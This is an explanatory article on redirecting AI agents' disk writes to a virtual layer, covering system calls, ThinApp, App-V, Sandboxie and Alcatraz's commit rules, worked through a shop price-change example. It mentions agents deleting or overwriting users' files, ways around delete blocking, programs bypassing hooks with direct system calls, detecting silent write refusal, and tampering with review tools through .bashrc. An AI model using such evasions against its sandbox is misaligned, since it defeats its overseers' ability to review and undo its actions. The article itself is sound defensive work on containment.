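# Can redirecting an AI agent's file writes to a virtual layer make its actions reversible and contained?

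## What does it mean to redirect an AI agent's writes?

Application virtualization runs a program on top of a software layer that redirects whatever the program writes to disk into a private store. The program runs as usual, and the files on the real disk stay unchanged. Commercial products have long done this for office software. In 2026, several research groups built similar layers for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on a computer.

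An AI agent working on someone's machine can overwrite or delete that person's files. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. If the agent's writes go to a private store, a person can review them before they change the real files and discard them if they are wrong.

### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

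A language model takes in text and produces text. To open a file or send an email, it needs a harness, an ordinary program that runs around the model and acts on what the model writes. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as a model plus a harness, and the harness as everything except the model. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists what the harness controls, including what text reaches the model, which tools the model may use, where the agent's working data is stored and when the run stops.

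The model and the harness work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model answers with either a final message or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and gives its settings. In Bolin's example, the tool is `shell`, which runs typed commands, and the settings are the command `cat README.md` (print the contents of this file) and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user request.

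Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it writes or edits on the user's machine. The closing message is often the least important result. Any lasting change that a tool call makes outside the model's own text is a side effect, whether the user wanted it or not.

Harnesses usually provide two sorts of tools for working with files. Built-in tools do common jobs such as reading or editing one file, and because the harness itself carries out the job, it can check which file is involved. The shell tool runs any command, and the harness can check only the command's text, which doesn't reliably show what the command will do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Blocking the delete command `rm` also does little to prevent deletion, because there are other ways to delete a file. Zhong and colleagues list several, including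 `unlink`, `find -delete` and a one-line Python call.

### A price change at a small shop

Consider a small online shop. The owner keeps the shop's files in one folder on a computer and asks an agent to put through a price change. The agent takes five steps:

- Step A reads a settings file that holds a secret key.
- Step B rewrites `prices.csv`, the price list.
- Step C runs a build script, which also deletes a folder of images.
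- Step D creates a discount code through an outside service.
- Step E emails that code to 200 customers.

Steps B and C change local files. Steps A, D and E raise other problems.

### From a command to the disk

Programs normally read and write files by making system calls, which are requests to the core of the operating system (the kernel). The kernel then accesses the disk for them. On Linux, a utility called `strace` prints every system call a program makes. The textbook chapter *Interlude* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2021) uses it to show the system calls behind familiar commands.

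Suppose the file `foo` contains the word "hello" and a user runs `cat foo`. The program first calls `open` with the file's name and gets back the number 3, a handle it uses to refer to the file in later calls. It calls `read` with that handle and receives six bytes: five letters and a line break. It calls `write` to put them on the screen. It then calls `read` again and receives zero bytes, which means the file has ended, and calls `close` to release the handle.

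Changing the file tree takes even fewer calls. The command `mv`, which renames a file, calls `rename` with the old name and the new one, and `rm` calls `unlink`. A program makes a folder with `mkdir` and removes it with `rmdir`, which fails unless the folder is empty.

To delete the folder of images in step C, the build script must `unlink` every image and then call `rmdir`. In step B, the agent's command may open `prices.csv` with a flag that cuts the file to zero length, and then write the new prices. The old prices are lost at the `open`, before any new data is written. Or the command may work as careful text editors do, writing the new version under a temporary name such as `prices.csv.tmp`, forcing it onto the disk, and then using `rename` to change its name to `prices.csv`. The rename puts the new file in place and deletes the old one in one step, which protects the shop owner against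 a crash halfway through. Neither method keeps the old list, so neither helps if a new price is wrong.

This translation makes redirection feasible. A shell command, a Python script and a compiled program with no readable source all reach the disk through the same small set of calls. Software that handles those calls can catch a change without interpreting the command that caused it. But it has to handle the whole set, because a layer that handled only `write` would miss the deletion of the images and the `rename` that replaced the old price list.

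### The write layer

A write layer is software that sits between a program and the disk. The real files on the disk are called the base. When the program reads a file it has not changed, the layer reads it from the base. When the program changes a file, the layer saves the change in a private store, and later reads of that file come from the store. When the program deletes a file, the layer adds a marker to the store and leaves the base file in place. At the end, someone either commits the changes, which applies them to the base, or discards them.

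Copy-on-write is the usual way to limit the overhead of redirecting writes. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) describes an agent sandbox (a restricted environment) that copies a file only when the agent first writes to it and sends every later access to the copy, so files the agent never modifies take up no extra space. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) uses copy-on-write to let an agent try several approaches in separate workspaces. An attempt that works is committed, and those that fail are discarded. In YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues built, only the user can decide whether to commit the agent's changes.

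Suppose the shop's agent runs steps B and C on a write layer. If it then looks in the folder, it finds the new prices and no images. An owner who opens the same folder outside the layer still finds the old prices and every image. The list of pending changes includes the deleted images, and the owner can discard the changes before they affect the real files.

### Reversible and contained

An action is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state. It is contained if its effects cannot reach anything outside a set boundary, such as one folder or one computer. An action can have one property without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a write layer provides both for file changes. Until the commit, the old files still exist and programs outside the layer still read them.

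Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made a similar distinction early on in *GoEX*. They argued that outcomes are easier to judge than proposed code, so language models should act first and people should check the results afterwards. Because acting first is risky, they added "undo" for actions the user can reverse and "damage confinement" for actions the user can't. Their standard example of an action with no undo is sending an email, which nobody can unsend after a short while. A cautious user could let the agent read mail but not send it.

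Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a feature that makes changes reversible without containing them. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program creates a checkpoint at every user prompt and keeps snapshots of the files that the agent changes with its editing tools. The user can later restore those files by rewinding to an earlier checkpoint, though this does not cover files changed by shell commands. But the agent edits the real files, so other programs on the computer can read the new version immediately. If the shop's website takes its prices straight from `prices.csv`, a customer can place an order at a mistaken price before the owner rewinds, and restoring the file does not cancel the order. *L3M* (2026) describes a harness that grades tools by how far their effects can be undone. One grade covers such cases, where the harness can restore the agent's own files and records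 but outsiders may have noticed the change in the meantime.

A sandbox with a writable folder is the opposite case. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands. By default, according to Anthropic, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder, and the first connection to a new internet domain needs approval. Suppose the owner runs step C in this sandbox and approves no connections. The script's effects are contained, because it cannot alter files elsewhere on the computer or send anything out. But it can still delete the images, which are in the project folder, and the sandbox keeps no copy of them. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* warns that code in the project folder can be modified in any arrangement that leaves the folder writable. *L3M* gives a tool that runs commands in a sandbox with no network an undo rating of "none".

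"Reversible" can also mean something stricter than getting the old files back. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist. Whoever undoes the action must already have the authority to write that state back without another person stepping in. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two.

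This matters because people disagree about fairly simple cases. Patil and colleagues' example of an undo is deleting a message already sent in Slack, a workplace chat service. Waghmare and Sufi put a message deliberately sent to outsiders in their least reversible class, even if the sender can delete it, because its readers still know what it said. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) takes the stricter view, arguing that an undo should be judged by its consequences: "Reverting a local file does not retract a release."

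The strict view is right about what people care about, but it makes containment part of the definition of "reversible". It is clearer to treat whether an outsider saw the change as a separate question about where the effects went. In the case of the mistaken price, the change to the file was reversible, but its effects were not contained. With that description, the owner knows what the rewind will fix and what it will leave behind.

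A rough version of the same split appears in the labels on agents' tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's supplier attach four optional hints. One marks whether the tool's changes are destructive or only add something, and another marks whether the tool deals with an "open world" of external parties. The other two mark whether the tool only reads and whether repeating a call is harmless. If the supplier leaves them out, each hint defaults to the riskier answer.

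These labels are only approximate. "Destructive" is weaker than "irreversible", since the hint doesn't include how to reverse the change or who has the authority to do it. When Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints on 481 tools into their own five classes, 118 of the results, about a quarter, differed from their draft ratings. The draft ratings are also judgments, so the gap measures disagreement, not error. The larger limitation is that labels don't restrict what a tool can do. A supplier can mark a tool as read-only even if it deletes files, and the protocol's maintainers advise anyone who needs a guarantee to get it from controls such as sandboxes and network restrictions.

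## How does application virtualization capture a program's disk writes?

A normal Windows installer spreads a program's files and settings across the computer, where they can conflict with those of other programs. Bjork's *VMware ThinApp 4.7 Essentials* gives the example of a virtualized Microsoft Office 2010 that starts to repair itself if it detects Office 2003 on the same computer. Application virtualization lets both versions run side by side by giving the newer one its own view of the disk, in which the older one doesn't appear.

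To virtualize a program, a packager, often someone in a company's IT department, runs its installer once on a clean computer, records the files and settings it adds, and bundles them into a package. Other computers then run the program from the package without installing it in the usual way.

ThinApp, the product Bjork describes, works this way. Omnissa, which now maintains it, still describes its purpose as eliminating conflicts between applications and simplifying their delivery (Omnissa, 2025). Microsoft's App-V and Altiris's layering software served much the same purpose. Sandboxie also redirects the changes that ordinary programs make, but it does so to protect the system from harm.

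All four products have to redirect writes because a program needs to save its settings somewhere without changing the package or the rest of the computer.

### Hooks and filter drivers

A Windows program rarely makes system calls directly. Instead, it calls functions in Windows' own libraries, which make the system calls for it. These libraries run inside the program's process (its running instance, with its own memory). A write layer can intercept a request inside the process or after it reaches the kernel.

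ThinApp intercepts a program's requests inside the program's own process. Every package contains a copy of ThinApp's runtime, which starts the program and places hooks on hundreds of Windows functions, according to Bjork. A hook diverts calls to other code before the function runs. When the program tries to open a file, the runtime can open a different one instead. Users don't have to install anything, because the runtime comes with the package.

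Hooks catch only the calls that pass through them. Bjork notes that ThinApp hooks only the functions it needs and leaves out calls to hardware such as graphics drivers. A program can also bypass hooks in the libraries by making a system call directly. Office software has little reason to do this, but a missed call could change any real file that the user can change, because ThinApp packages run with the user's normal permissions.

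Sandboxie also redirects files inside the process, but it has a safeguard in case its hooks miss a call. Sandboxie-Plus' *Isolation Mechanism* explains that Sandboxie starts each program with permission to access almost nothing. Its driver and hooks then give back the access the program needs, under the sandbox's rules. A program that bypasses the hooks still has the restricted permissions, so a stray write normally fails with an "access denied" error. For an AI agent, a visible error is much better than an unrecorded change to a real file, which may go unnoticed.

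An alternative to hooks is a filter driver, which runs in the kernel and examines file requests on their way to the disk, so it intercepts requests even from programs that skip the libraries. Altiris used one. App-V 5 intercepts requests both inside the process and in the kernel. TMurgent, a site about application packaging, traced its file and registry calls through one library inside the process and then three filter drivers.

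Filter drivers have their own drawbacks. Someone with administrator rights must install the driver, and a fault in the kernel can crash the whole computer. The driver also receives requests from every program on the machine, so it must identify which ones to redirect.

Both methods can miss a write that a program delegates to another program. A hook in the first program doesn't intercept the second program's call. A filter driver does, but as a request from the second program, which may not belong to the layer. VMware's *ThinApp Package.ini Parameters Reference Guide* (2018) warns about this with COM, a Windows system that lets one program use another's components. A component that runs outside the virtual environment can change the real computer. ThinApp therefore runs such components inside by default, but a packager can exempt those that don't work there. VMware gives the example of a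 virtual copy of the database program Access that sends email through an ordinary installation of Lotus Notes.

Application virtualization is also limited for programs that bring their own kernel drivers, such as antivirus software. According to a VMware deployment guide, those drivers must stay in the real operating system.

### One write, step by step

Suppose a program in a ThinApp package changes `C:\Windows\win.ini`, an old Windows settings file, and the packager has configured ThinApp to redirect changes in that folder.

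1. The program calls a Windows function to open the file for writing, and a hook catches the call.
2. ThinApp copies `win.ini` into its private store.
3. ThinApp opens the copy and gives the program a handle to it.
4. The program writes its changes through that handle, so they go to the copy.
5. When the program next opens `C:\Windows\win.ini`, even just to read it, ThinApp returns the copy.

The program uses the same path throughout, and the real `win.ini` never changes. Bjork notes that companies often use this to let staff without administrator rights run programs that write to `C:\Windows`.

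ThinApp makes the copy when the program opens the file, before the program writes any data. If a command empties the file as it opens it, as step B of the price change might, only the copy loses its contents. Bjork points out that copying this early can leave files in the store that a program opened for writing but never changed. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every file in the store was changed.

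Sandboxie follows nearly the same rule, and Sandboxie-Plus' *Sandbox Hierarchy* shows where each file goes. If a program creates `C:\NEW.TXT`, Sandboxie stores the file in the sandbox's folder as `drive\C\NEW.TXT`. If the sandbox already has a copy of a file, the program gets the copy. If there is no copy and the program is only reading the file, it gets read-only access to the original.

According to VMware, ThinApp instead finds its copies through an index of the files in its store, so it doesn't have to check both the store and the real disk every time. The program can't see a file that someone copies into the store by hand, because the index doesn't list it.

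### The Windows registry

Windows programs keep many of their settings in the registry, a database of values stored in folder-like keys. If a layer redirected only file writes, a program could still change the real settings, so the products redirect registry changes too.

App-V combines three registries into one view. According to Microsoft's *Application publishing and client interaction*, it looks for a value first among the program's captured changes, then in the package's registry, then in the real one, and stops when it finds it. Sandboxie stores a new key at `HKEY_LOCAL_MACHINE\Software\NewKey` under `machine\Software\NewKey` in the sandbox's own registry. A file copied into the sandbox replaces the whole original in the program's view, but a key there may hold only some of the values while the rest still come from the real registry.

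Some registry keys, which Microsoft calls pass-through keys, bypass App-V's private registry because other programs or Windows itself need the real values. By default, these include the keys for company-wide policies and the user's Internet Settings, where Windows stores the user's proxy server setting (a proxy server is a computer that relays web traffic). If a virtualized program changes this setting, the change can affect other programs, and discarding the program's captured changes will not restore the old value.

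### ThinApp's isolation modes

Packagers set an isolation mode to choose how much of the real computer a ThinApp program can read and change. The table follows the definitions from VMware and Bjork. "Package files" are those the packager captured, and "real files" are all other files on the computer.

| Mode | What the program can read | Where new files and changes to real files go | Where changes to package files go |
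|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Real files and package files | The real disk | The private store |
| WriteCopy | Real files and package files | The private store | The private store |
| Full | Package files only | The private store (for new files; real files are hidden) | The private store |

Of the three modes, only WriteCopy matches a write layer for an agent, which has to read the user's files to do its work. Merged mode lets the program damage real files much as an installed program could, and Full mode hides them from the program. In one of Bjork's examples, a packager sets `C:\Temp` to Full, and a virtualized Firefox finds the folder empty although it contains a real file. VMware advises against Full mode for a whole package, because the program could no longer load the Windows libraries it needs. Packagers use it for individual folders.

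A mode applies to a folder and everything below it, unless a subfolder has its own mode. The packager sets the default mode in `Package.ini` and overrides it for a particular folder in that folder's own `##Attributes.ini`. Suppose the default is WriteCopy, but the packager sets `C:\Shop` to Merged. The subfolder `C:\Shop\images` is then also Merged, so a program that edits the images changes the real files. To protect them, the packager has to give `images` its own `##Attributes.ini` that sets the mode to WriteCopy.

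If the packager tightens a mode later, the change may not take effect immediately, because ThinApp saves the modes in its private store while the program runs. VMware notes that the packager may have to delete the store after changing the modes. Deleting it also removes all the changes the store has captured.

### Writes that reach the real disk

WriteCopy doesn't capture everything. Omnissa's *Set File System Isolation Modes* (2024) describes it as restricting "most modifications" to the private store, and documentation from VMware lists the exceptions:

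- Writes to network drives go to the real drive by default.
- Writes to removable disks, such as USB sticks, also go to the real disk by default.
- ThinApp sets the Desktop and My Documents folders to Merged, even if the packager chooses WriteCopy for the package.

If the owner of the small online shop keeps the price list in My Documents, a program in WriteCopy mode will overwrite the real list, even though an owner who went by the mode's name would expect to be able to discard the change.

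These defaults make sense for office software, where people want to find their saved documents in the usual place. VMware gives shared work as one reason not to capture writes to network drives, but a packager can set `SandboxNetworkDrives=1` to capture them. Bjork works in WriteCopy mode while building a package, then switches the default to Merged before giving it to users so that they don't lose track of files that ended up in the private store. VMware's main capture wizard defaults to Merged, while its command-line tool `snapshot.exe` defaults to WriteCopy.

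Sandboxie is stricter about network folders. When a program changes a file on a remote share, Sandboxie's default layout places the changed file in `share\servername\sharename` inside the sandbox.

ThinApp is still a current product. Omnissa released version 2603 on April 14, 2026, and plans to give it general support until April 2029.

### Altiris layers, App-V and Sandboxie

Altiris organized a computer's software into layers that an administrator could switch on and off. Route Fifty's *Altiris Software Virtualization Solution* (2008) describes how each layer stored the captured program in a read-only part and kept the user's changes separately. An administrator could also reset a layer. According to a patent on the method, reproduced by USPTO.report, when a program requests a file, the system software searches the active layers for the one that owns it.

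Altiris also had data layers, which captured changes to chosen folders. This is close to what the shop owner needs, because the layer belongs to a folder rather than a packaged program. Symantec later renamed the product Workspace Virtualization. It is unclear whether anyone still supports it in 2026.

According to Microsoft's documentation, App-V keeps a pristine copy of a program's files in a package store and writes any changes to separate copy-on-write folders. Repairing the program removes those changes. The folder used depends on where the program would normally have written the change. Changes to roaming settings, which follow a user from one computer to another, go to one folder, and most others go to a folder that stays on the machine.

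According to ADMIN Magazine, App-V 5 makes no writable copies of file types that it counts as executable, an exception that leaves those files in effect read-only. This protects an office program from tampering, but a coding agent asked to fix a program in the package would be unable to save its work.

Microsoft stopped supporting the App-V servers, which distribute packages across a company, on April 14, 2026, but it is keeping the client, which runs on each computer and redirects programs' writes. A Microsoft engineer writing as SGERN (2024) announced in *M.A.D. Day 2024* that future versions of Windows would include the client and that it would keep getting bug and security fixes. Microsoft had planned to remove the client but found that its newer package format, MSIX, was not a complete replacement.

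Sandboxie is now open source and comes in two editions. Sandboxie-Plus' *Sandboxie Plus / Classic* explains that both have the same core and level of security, but Plus has a newer interface with added features such as snapshots of a whole sandbox. Sandboxie covers more than files and the registry. Sandboxie-Plus' *Frequently Asked Questions* lists several channels that programs use to communicate with each other, and covering these helps with the problem of one program asking another to make a write. In the same FAQ, Sandboxie-Plus claims that the software works "without risk of being circumvented". That seems too strong, since its documentation mentions built-in exceptions that let sandboxed programs reach some outside channels so that they work properly.

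### Does everything end up in a single file?

Application virtualization usually stores a program's package in one place, often a single file. It usually doesn't store the program's captured disk changes that way, although the layer is commonly described as redirecting all disk operations to one place.

ThinApp probably fits the description best. VMware advertises in a datasheet that ThinApp packs an application and its settings into "a single executable". But the changes the program makes later go to the private store, which ThinApp's documentation calls the sandbox. Bjork writes that they are kept as ordinary files in a normal folder, "not in a binary blob". If a program changes its settings file, the user can open the new version in Notepad and back it up or restore it separately, and antivirus software can scan it. Only the registry changes are in a database, which Omnissa's *Sandbox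 Structure* (2024) identifies as `Registry.rw.tvr`.

An App-V package also arrives as one file, a ZIP-like container with the extension `.appv`. Microsoft suggests renaming a copy to `.zip` to look inside. The client unpacks the package into a folder on the user's computer. Captured changes go to the separate copy-on-write folders and the registry, so neither the unpacked package nor the writable store is a single file.

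Altiris used the single file to move a layer between computers. ITPro's *Altiris Software Virtualisation Solution 2.1* describes how an administrator exported a layer as a VSA file, which the user then imported and activated. That doesn't establish how an active layer stored its changes.

Sandboxie runs programs as they are, so it has no package. An ordinary sandbox is a folder tree with a separate file, `RegHive`, for the registry.

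The difference affects how easily someone can check an agent's work. With a folder of ordinary files, the shop owner could open the new `prices.csv` in a spreadsheet and compare it with the old one. A single database file is easier to copy or move but needs special software to read. AgentFS, a recent system for AI agents, keeps an agent's files in one database file.

### From packaged programs to agents

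The basic mechanism would work just as well for an agent, and discarding the results is simple. Omnissa's *Locating the ThinApp Sandbox* (2026) explains that deleting the private store returns the application to its captured state. The registry matters less for agents on Linux, where programs mostly keep their settings in files.

Application virtualization assumes that someone knows the program in advance, which doesn't carry over to AI agents. A packager can test an application, see what breaks and adjust the settings, though this often takes work. SGERN reports that in Microsoft's investigations with some of its business customers, 80% to 90% of applications worked in App-V without further changes, against about 30% in MSIX. An agent may write a script and run it seconds later, which leaves no time for a packager to test it.

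An agent also starts many other programs, and the layer has to cover each of them or their writes will go to the real disk. In step C of the price change, for example, the shell starts the build script, which may start an image converter, a compiler or an installer. ThinApp has a general setting for programs that the packaged one starts, plus a list of exceptions that the packager specifies by name. Omnissa's release notes recommend one such exception, for the Windows installer `msiexec.exe`, to stop a crash in the 2010 versions of Word and PowerPoint. Nobody could write such a list for every program an agent might run.

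Sandboxie's approach suits an agent better because nobody has to specify beforehand which programs will run. As Sandboxie-Plus' *Code Injection* describes, Windows notifies Sandboxie's driver whenever a process starts. The driver checks whether the new process belongs in a sandbox and, if so, holds it until Sandboxie has inserted its own code.

Another option is to redirect every program's writes on a disk. Microsoft's *File-Based Write Filter (FBWF) Technical Reference (POSReady 7)* (2013) describes a filter for specialized Windows machines that sends all changes on a protected volume (a disk or part of one) to memory, where the system's designer can choose to discard them. A child program can't escape such a filter by being left off a list. But if the shop owner were working on the same disk, the filter would capture the owner's edits too, and discarding all the changes would lose them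 along with the agent's.

The products also differ from an agent's write layer in what is meant to happen to the captured changes. ThinApp reloads them the next time the program starts, so a user's settings can stay in the private store for years without review. An agent's captured changes are usually the work the user asked for, so someone has to commit them. Sandboxie comes closest to supporting this step. Sandboxie-Plus' *Files And Folders View* shows the user everything in a sandbox and separately lists "Quick Recovery" folders for files the user is likely to want back.

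## How can captured changes be inspected and merged into the real disk?

Unlike a program's saved settings, an agent's work can't just stay in the private store. In the 2000s, a research group at Stony Brook University used a Linux system called Alcatraz to work out how to review and commit captured changes.

*Isolated program execution* (Liang, Venkatakrishnan and Sekar, 2003) described the first version, which sent an untrusted program's file changes to a "modification cache", listed the changed files when the program finished, and let the user commit or discard them. It had no systematic way to handle files that someone else had changed in the meantime. *One-way Isolation* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2005) supplied rules for committing changes and moved the layer into the kernel. *Alcatraz* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2009) refined the rules and compared the two versions.

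The group calls this arrangement one-way isolation, because a program inside the layer can read the host computer's files but can't change them. A virtual machine, which imitates a separate computer, usually isolates in both directions, so the user has to copy the host's files and software into it and keep the copies up to date.

Application virtualization already came close to one-way isolation, but it lacked a way to commit changes to the host. Liang and colleagues described the focus of Altiris's product and Microsoft's SoftGrid (later App-V) as "pure isolation" and found nothing in the documentation to suggest that users could commit changes. Jain, Shafique and colleagues (2008), in *Application-Level Isolation and Recovery with Solitude*, stated outright that SoftGrid didn't allow it.

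### Refusing a write or redirecting it

The two ways to keep a write away from the real system are to refuse the request (restriction) and to carry it out on a private copy (redirection).

A layer can reject a write openly, by returning an error, or silently, by reporting success and doing nothing. Silent rejection lets the program keep running, but it causes problems when the program reads back what it wrote, as programs often do. For example, the build script in step C of the price change might save a list of product pages to a temporary file, then open that file to build each page. If the layer has dropped the write, the file isn't there, and the script crashes or builds an empty site. Liang and colleagues add that a malicious program can read back its own writes to detect that they have no effect.

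Redirection avoids this problem as long as later reads go to the same private copy. Alcatraz therefore redirects file changes and, as a last resort, restricts requests such as setting the system clock, loading kernel modules or sending signals to outside processes. It also blocks most network traffic.

Permission rules don't solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues give the example of a file compression program, which needs permission to replace the original file but could use it to save a useless file instead, effectively deleting the original. It would be very hard to write a rule that allows real compression and forbids this, but a person who opens the result can tell immediately which one happened.

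### The isolation file system

Alcatraz's write layer, the isolation file system, uses copy-on write and keeps the copies in temporary storage. The first version runs outside the kernel without administrator rights and relies on `ptrace`, a Linux facility that lets one process monitor another's system calls. Of the 243 system calls in the Linux kernel at the time, 34 concerned the file system, and the tool mainly has to handle the ones that name a path. After a file is opened, reads and writes follow its handle to the private copy, as in ThinApp.

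Folder listings take more work because the kernel delivers long ones in batches. The tool must remove the names of files that the program has deleted, but if it removed every name in a batch, the program would receive an empty result and treat it as the end of the listing. The tool therefore collects the full listing before removing the deleted names and adding the new ones.

Permissions are harder still. If a program gives itself permission to enter a folder, the tool can record the change, but the kernel still denies access because it checks the real folder. Liang and colleagues fixed this by building a second version of the tool inside the kernel, at the virtual file system, which every file request passes through regardless of the disk's format. It also handles hard links, which give one file several names. If `prices.csv` is also available as `current.csv`, a change made under one name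 has to appear under the other.

The kernel version was also much faster. The table gives the slowdown that Liang and colleagues measured for programs running inside each version.

| Task | User-level version | Kernel version |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing a 31 MB document or archiving a 26 MB folder | 30–80% | 3–12% |
| Serving web pages with Apache | About 40% | About 2% |
| Postmark, a test that creates, reads, writes and deletes many files | 34% | 18% |
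| Compiling a large program (Am-utils) | About 60% | Under 2% |

The two versions ran on different computers, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Alcatraz is too old to use for an agent today. Stony Brook University's *Alcatraz* page lists only Linux systems from the early and mid-2000s as compatible. However, Alcatraz's rules for reviewing and committing changes don't depend on those systems.

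### Reviewing the changes

When the program finishes, Alcatraz lists the files that the program changed. The user can open them in ordinary software, such as an image viewer, or run `diff`, which shows the differences between two text files. The user can also export selected files to another folder without changing the originals.

A malicious program could tamper with the tools used to review its changes. For example, it could edit `.bashrc`, a file of commands that runs when a shell starts, so that typing `diff` runs a fake version that hides harmful changes. Liang and colleagues therefore recommend running the tools outside the virtual layer, with read-only access to the files inside. This also keeps the tools' own changes, such as a browser's history, off the list of changes to review.

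To test the review, the researchers added an attack to a free program that makes photo albums. The altered program also appended a key to `.ssh/authorized_keys`, which controls who can log in without a password, so the attacker could have logged in to the user's account later. A rule against writing files would also have stopped the program from making the album. With Alcatraz, the program ran normally, and the researchers spotted the altered key file in the list of changes and discarded all the changes.

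Another test involved an honest mistake, in which the researchers installed the Mozilla browser in the system folder `/usr/bin` instead of the browser's own folder. The list showed many new files in `/usr/bin`, so they discarded the installation and ran it again with the right folder. They then visited several websites to check that the browser worked, and committed the installation.

These tests show that the list contains the necessary information, but they are weaker evidence that an ordinary user would notice a problem, because the researchers had planted the attack themselves and knew what to look for. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what to commit takes some systems expertise. Newer systems require it too. Zhong and colleagues illustrate YoloFS's review with a list that includes a new key in `authorized_keys`, a deleted audit log and a script renamed to `.bashrc`. A shop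 owner might not recognize any of the three as an attack, particularly among hundreds of legitimate changes.

### Three rules for committing automatically

While an agent works inside the layer, the owner and other programs keep using the real files, so some of these files may have changed by the time of the commit. The layer needs a rule for when it can commit without anyone's approval.

Liang and colleagues borrowed their candidates from databases, which group actions into units called transactions. They treat everything that happened inside the layer as one transaction, T<sub>i</sub>, and everything that happened outside it during the same period as another, T<sub>h</sub> (h for host). A transaction's read set, RS(T), is the set of files and folders it read, and its write set, WS(T), is the set it wrote.

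**Noninterference** requires that neither side touched anything the other changed. It has three conditions, where ∅ means the empty set:

- RS(T<sub>i</sub>) ∩ WS(T<sub>h</sub>) = ∅. The agent read nothing that changed outside.
- RS(T<sub>h</sub>) ∩ WS(T<sub>i</sub>) = ∅. Nobody outside read anything that the agent changed.
- WS(T<sub>i</sub>) ∩ WS(T<sub>h</sub>) = ∅. The two sides changed nothing in common.

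The rule's results are easy to predict, but it blocks many harmless commits. For example, if the shop's website reads `prices.csv` once during the agent's run, the second condition fails, even though the website got the same old prices it would have if the agent had started later.

**Serializability**, the usual standard in databases, requires the result to be the same as if one transaction had finished before the other began, in either order. A merge that meets this standard can still surprise a reviewer. Suppose the agent edits `prices.csv` and the owner deletes the real file during the run. If the agent's work counts as coming first, the correct result is that the file no longer exists. The owner would approve the new prices in the layer and then find the file gone from the disk, with no way to recover it.

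**Atomic execution at commit time** allows only one order. The real disk must end up as if the outside changes came first and the agent's whole run then happened instantly at the commit. As a result, every file that the agent read or wrote matches what the reviewer saw inside the layer. Liang and colleagues chose this rule because its results are easy to understand and a layer can check it with very little information about the outside.

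### The timestamp test

Unix systems record only when a file was last read and last changed, not a full history. A layer could get that history by monitoring every outside program, but the researchers didn't want to alter how those programs ran. Inside the layer, they could record the time of every read and write.

The layer can commit if, for every file the agent read, the agent's first read came after the last outside change. The result is then the same as if the whole run had happened at the moment of the commit. Moving the run to that moment wouldn't affect outside programs, which never saw the agent's changes, and the agent's writes would have the same effect. Only its reads could differ, and only if a file changed outside after the agent read it.

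Suppose the agent runs from 10:00 to 10:30, and the owner approves the commit at 10:40. The table shows three possible histories for `prices.csv`.

| Agent's first read | Owner's last edit to the real file | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:05 | 10:02 | The layer commits |
| 10:05 | 10:20 | Conflict |
| Never (the agent replaces the whole file at 10:06) | 10:20 | The layer commits, and the owner's edit is lost |

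If the owner made the edit at 10:02, the agent worked from the latest version, so its new list can safely replace the real one. Noninterference would have blocked this commit. If the owner made the edit at 10:20, the agent's list is based on an older version, and committing it would erase the edit. Reading the file again at 10:25 wouldn't clear the conflict, because the agent may already have acted on what it read at 10:05.

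In the third, more worrying history, an agent might generate the price list from a supplier's spreadsheet, empty the old file without reading it and write the new prices. Alcatraz finds no conflict because the agent never read the old file. This follows from the rule, since an agent that ran at 10:40 would also have replaced the owner's edit, but the owner would probably want a warning.

Solitude, the system that Jain and colleagues built, commits a changed file only if the real version hasn't changed since the file first entered the layer, which in this case was at 10:06. However, this check covers only the files that a program changes. Suppose the agent calculates the new prices from `costs.csv`, which it reads at 10:03, and the owner corrects a cost at 10:15. Alcatraz would report a conflict because the agent used an old cost. Solitude would commit the outdated prices because the real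 `prices.csv` hasn't changed. An agent's layer would benefit from using both checks.

### Log files and folders

Many programs append lines to the same log file. Suppose the agent's build script appends a line to `shop.log` inside the layer at 10:10, and the website appends a new order to the real log at 10:25. If both appends counted only as writes, the layer would commit and its copy would replace the real log, deleting the order.

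Alcatraz prevents this by counting an append, or any other change that doesn't first empty the file, as a read followed by a write, because old contents remain in the file. The read at 10:10 came before the outside change at 10:25, so the layer reports a conflict.

The conflict protects the order, but it is unnecessary because the log could hold both lines. Liang and colleagues therefore compare three versions of a log: the original, the current one outside the layer and the one inside it. If both newer versions differ from the original only by lines added at the end, the layer can append both sets of lines to the original.

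Folders cause a similar problem. To open `prices.csv`, the agent must look up its name in the shop's folder, which counts as reading the folder. If the owner saves an unrelated invoice there at 10:15, the folder has changed after the agent read it, and the basic test reports a conflict. Alcatraz instead compares the names someone outside created or deleted with the names the program looked up. If no name is in both groups, there is no conflict. If some are, the commit can still go ahead as long as the outside changes to those names came before the program looked them up.

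The researchers limited these exceptions to logs and folders because inferring what happened from the final state alone is risky. If a file is missing, for example, the final state doesn't show whether someone renamed it before deleting it. The researchers would merge changes to other text files this way only with the user's input.

### Ways out of a conflict

When the test fails, Alcatraz lists the files and operations in conflict and leaves the user three options.

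- **Abort.** The user discards the program's changes, which makes sense if the outside changes have made them useless.
- **Retry.** The user discards the changes, runs the program again on the current files and tries to commit the new result. This suits a conflict that is unlikely to recur, such as one with a scheduled job.
- **Merge by hand.** The user examines the conflicting files and decides what the final versions should contain.

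Retrying is less attractive for an agent than for an ordinary program. Liang and colleagues expected a second run to have the same effect as the first, but a language model may take different steps the second time, so the owner would have to review everything again. If the agent has already emailed the discount code to 200 customers, a second run might also email them again.

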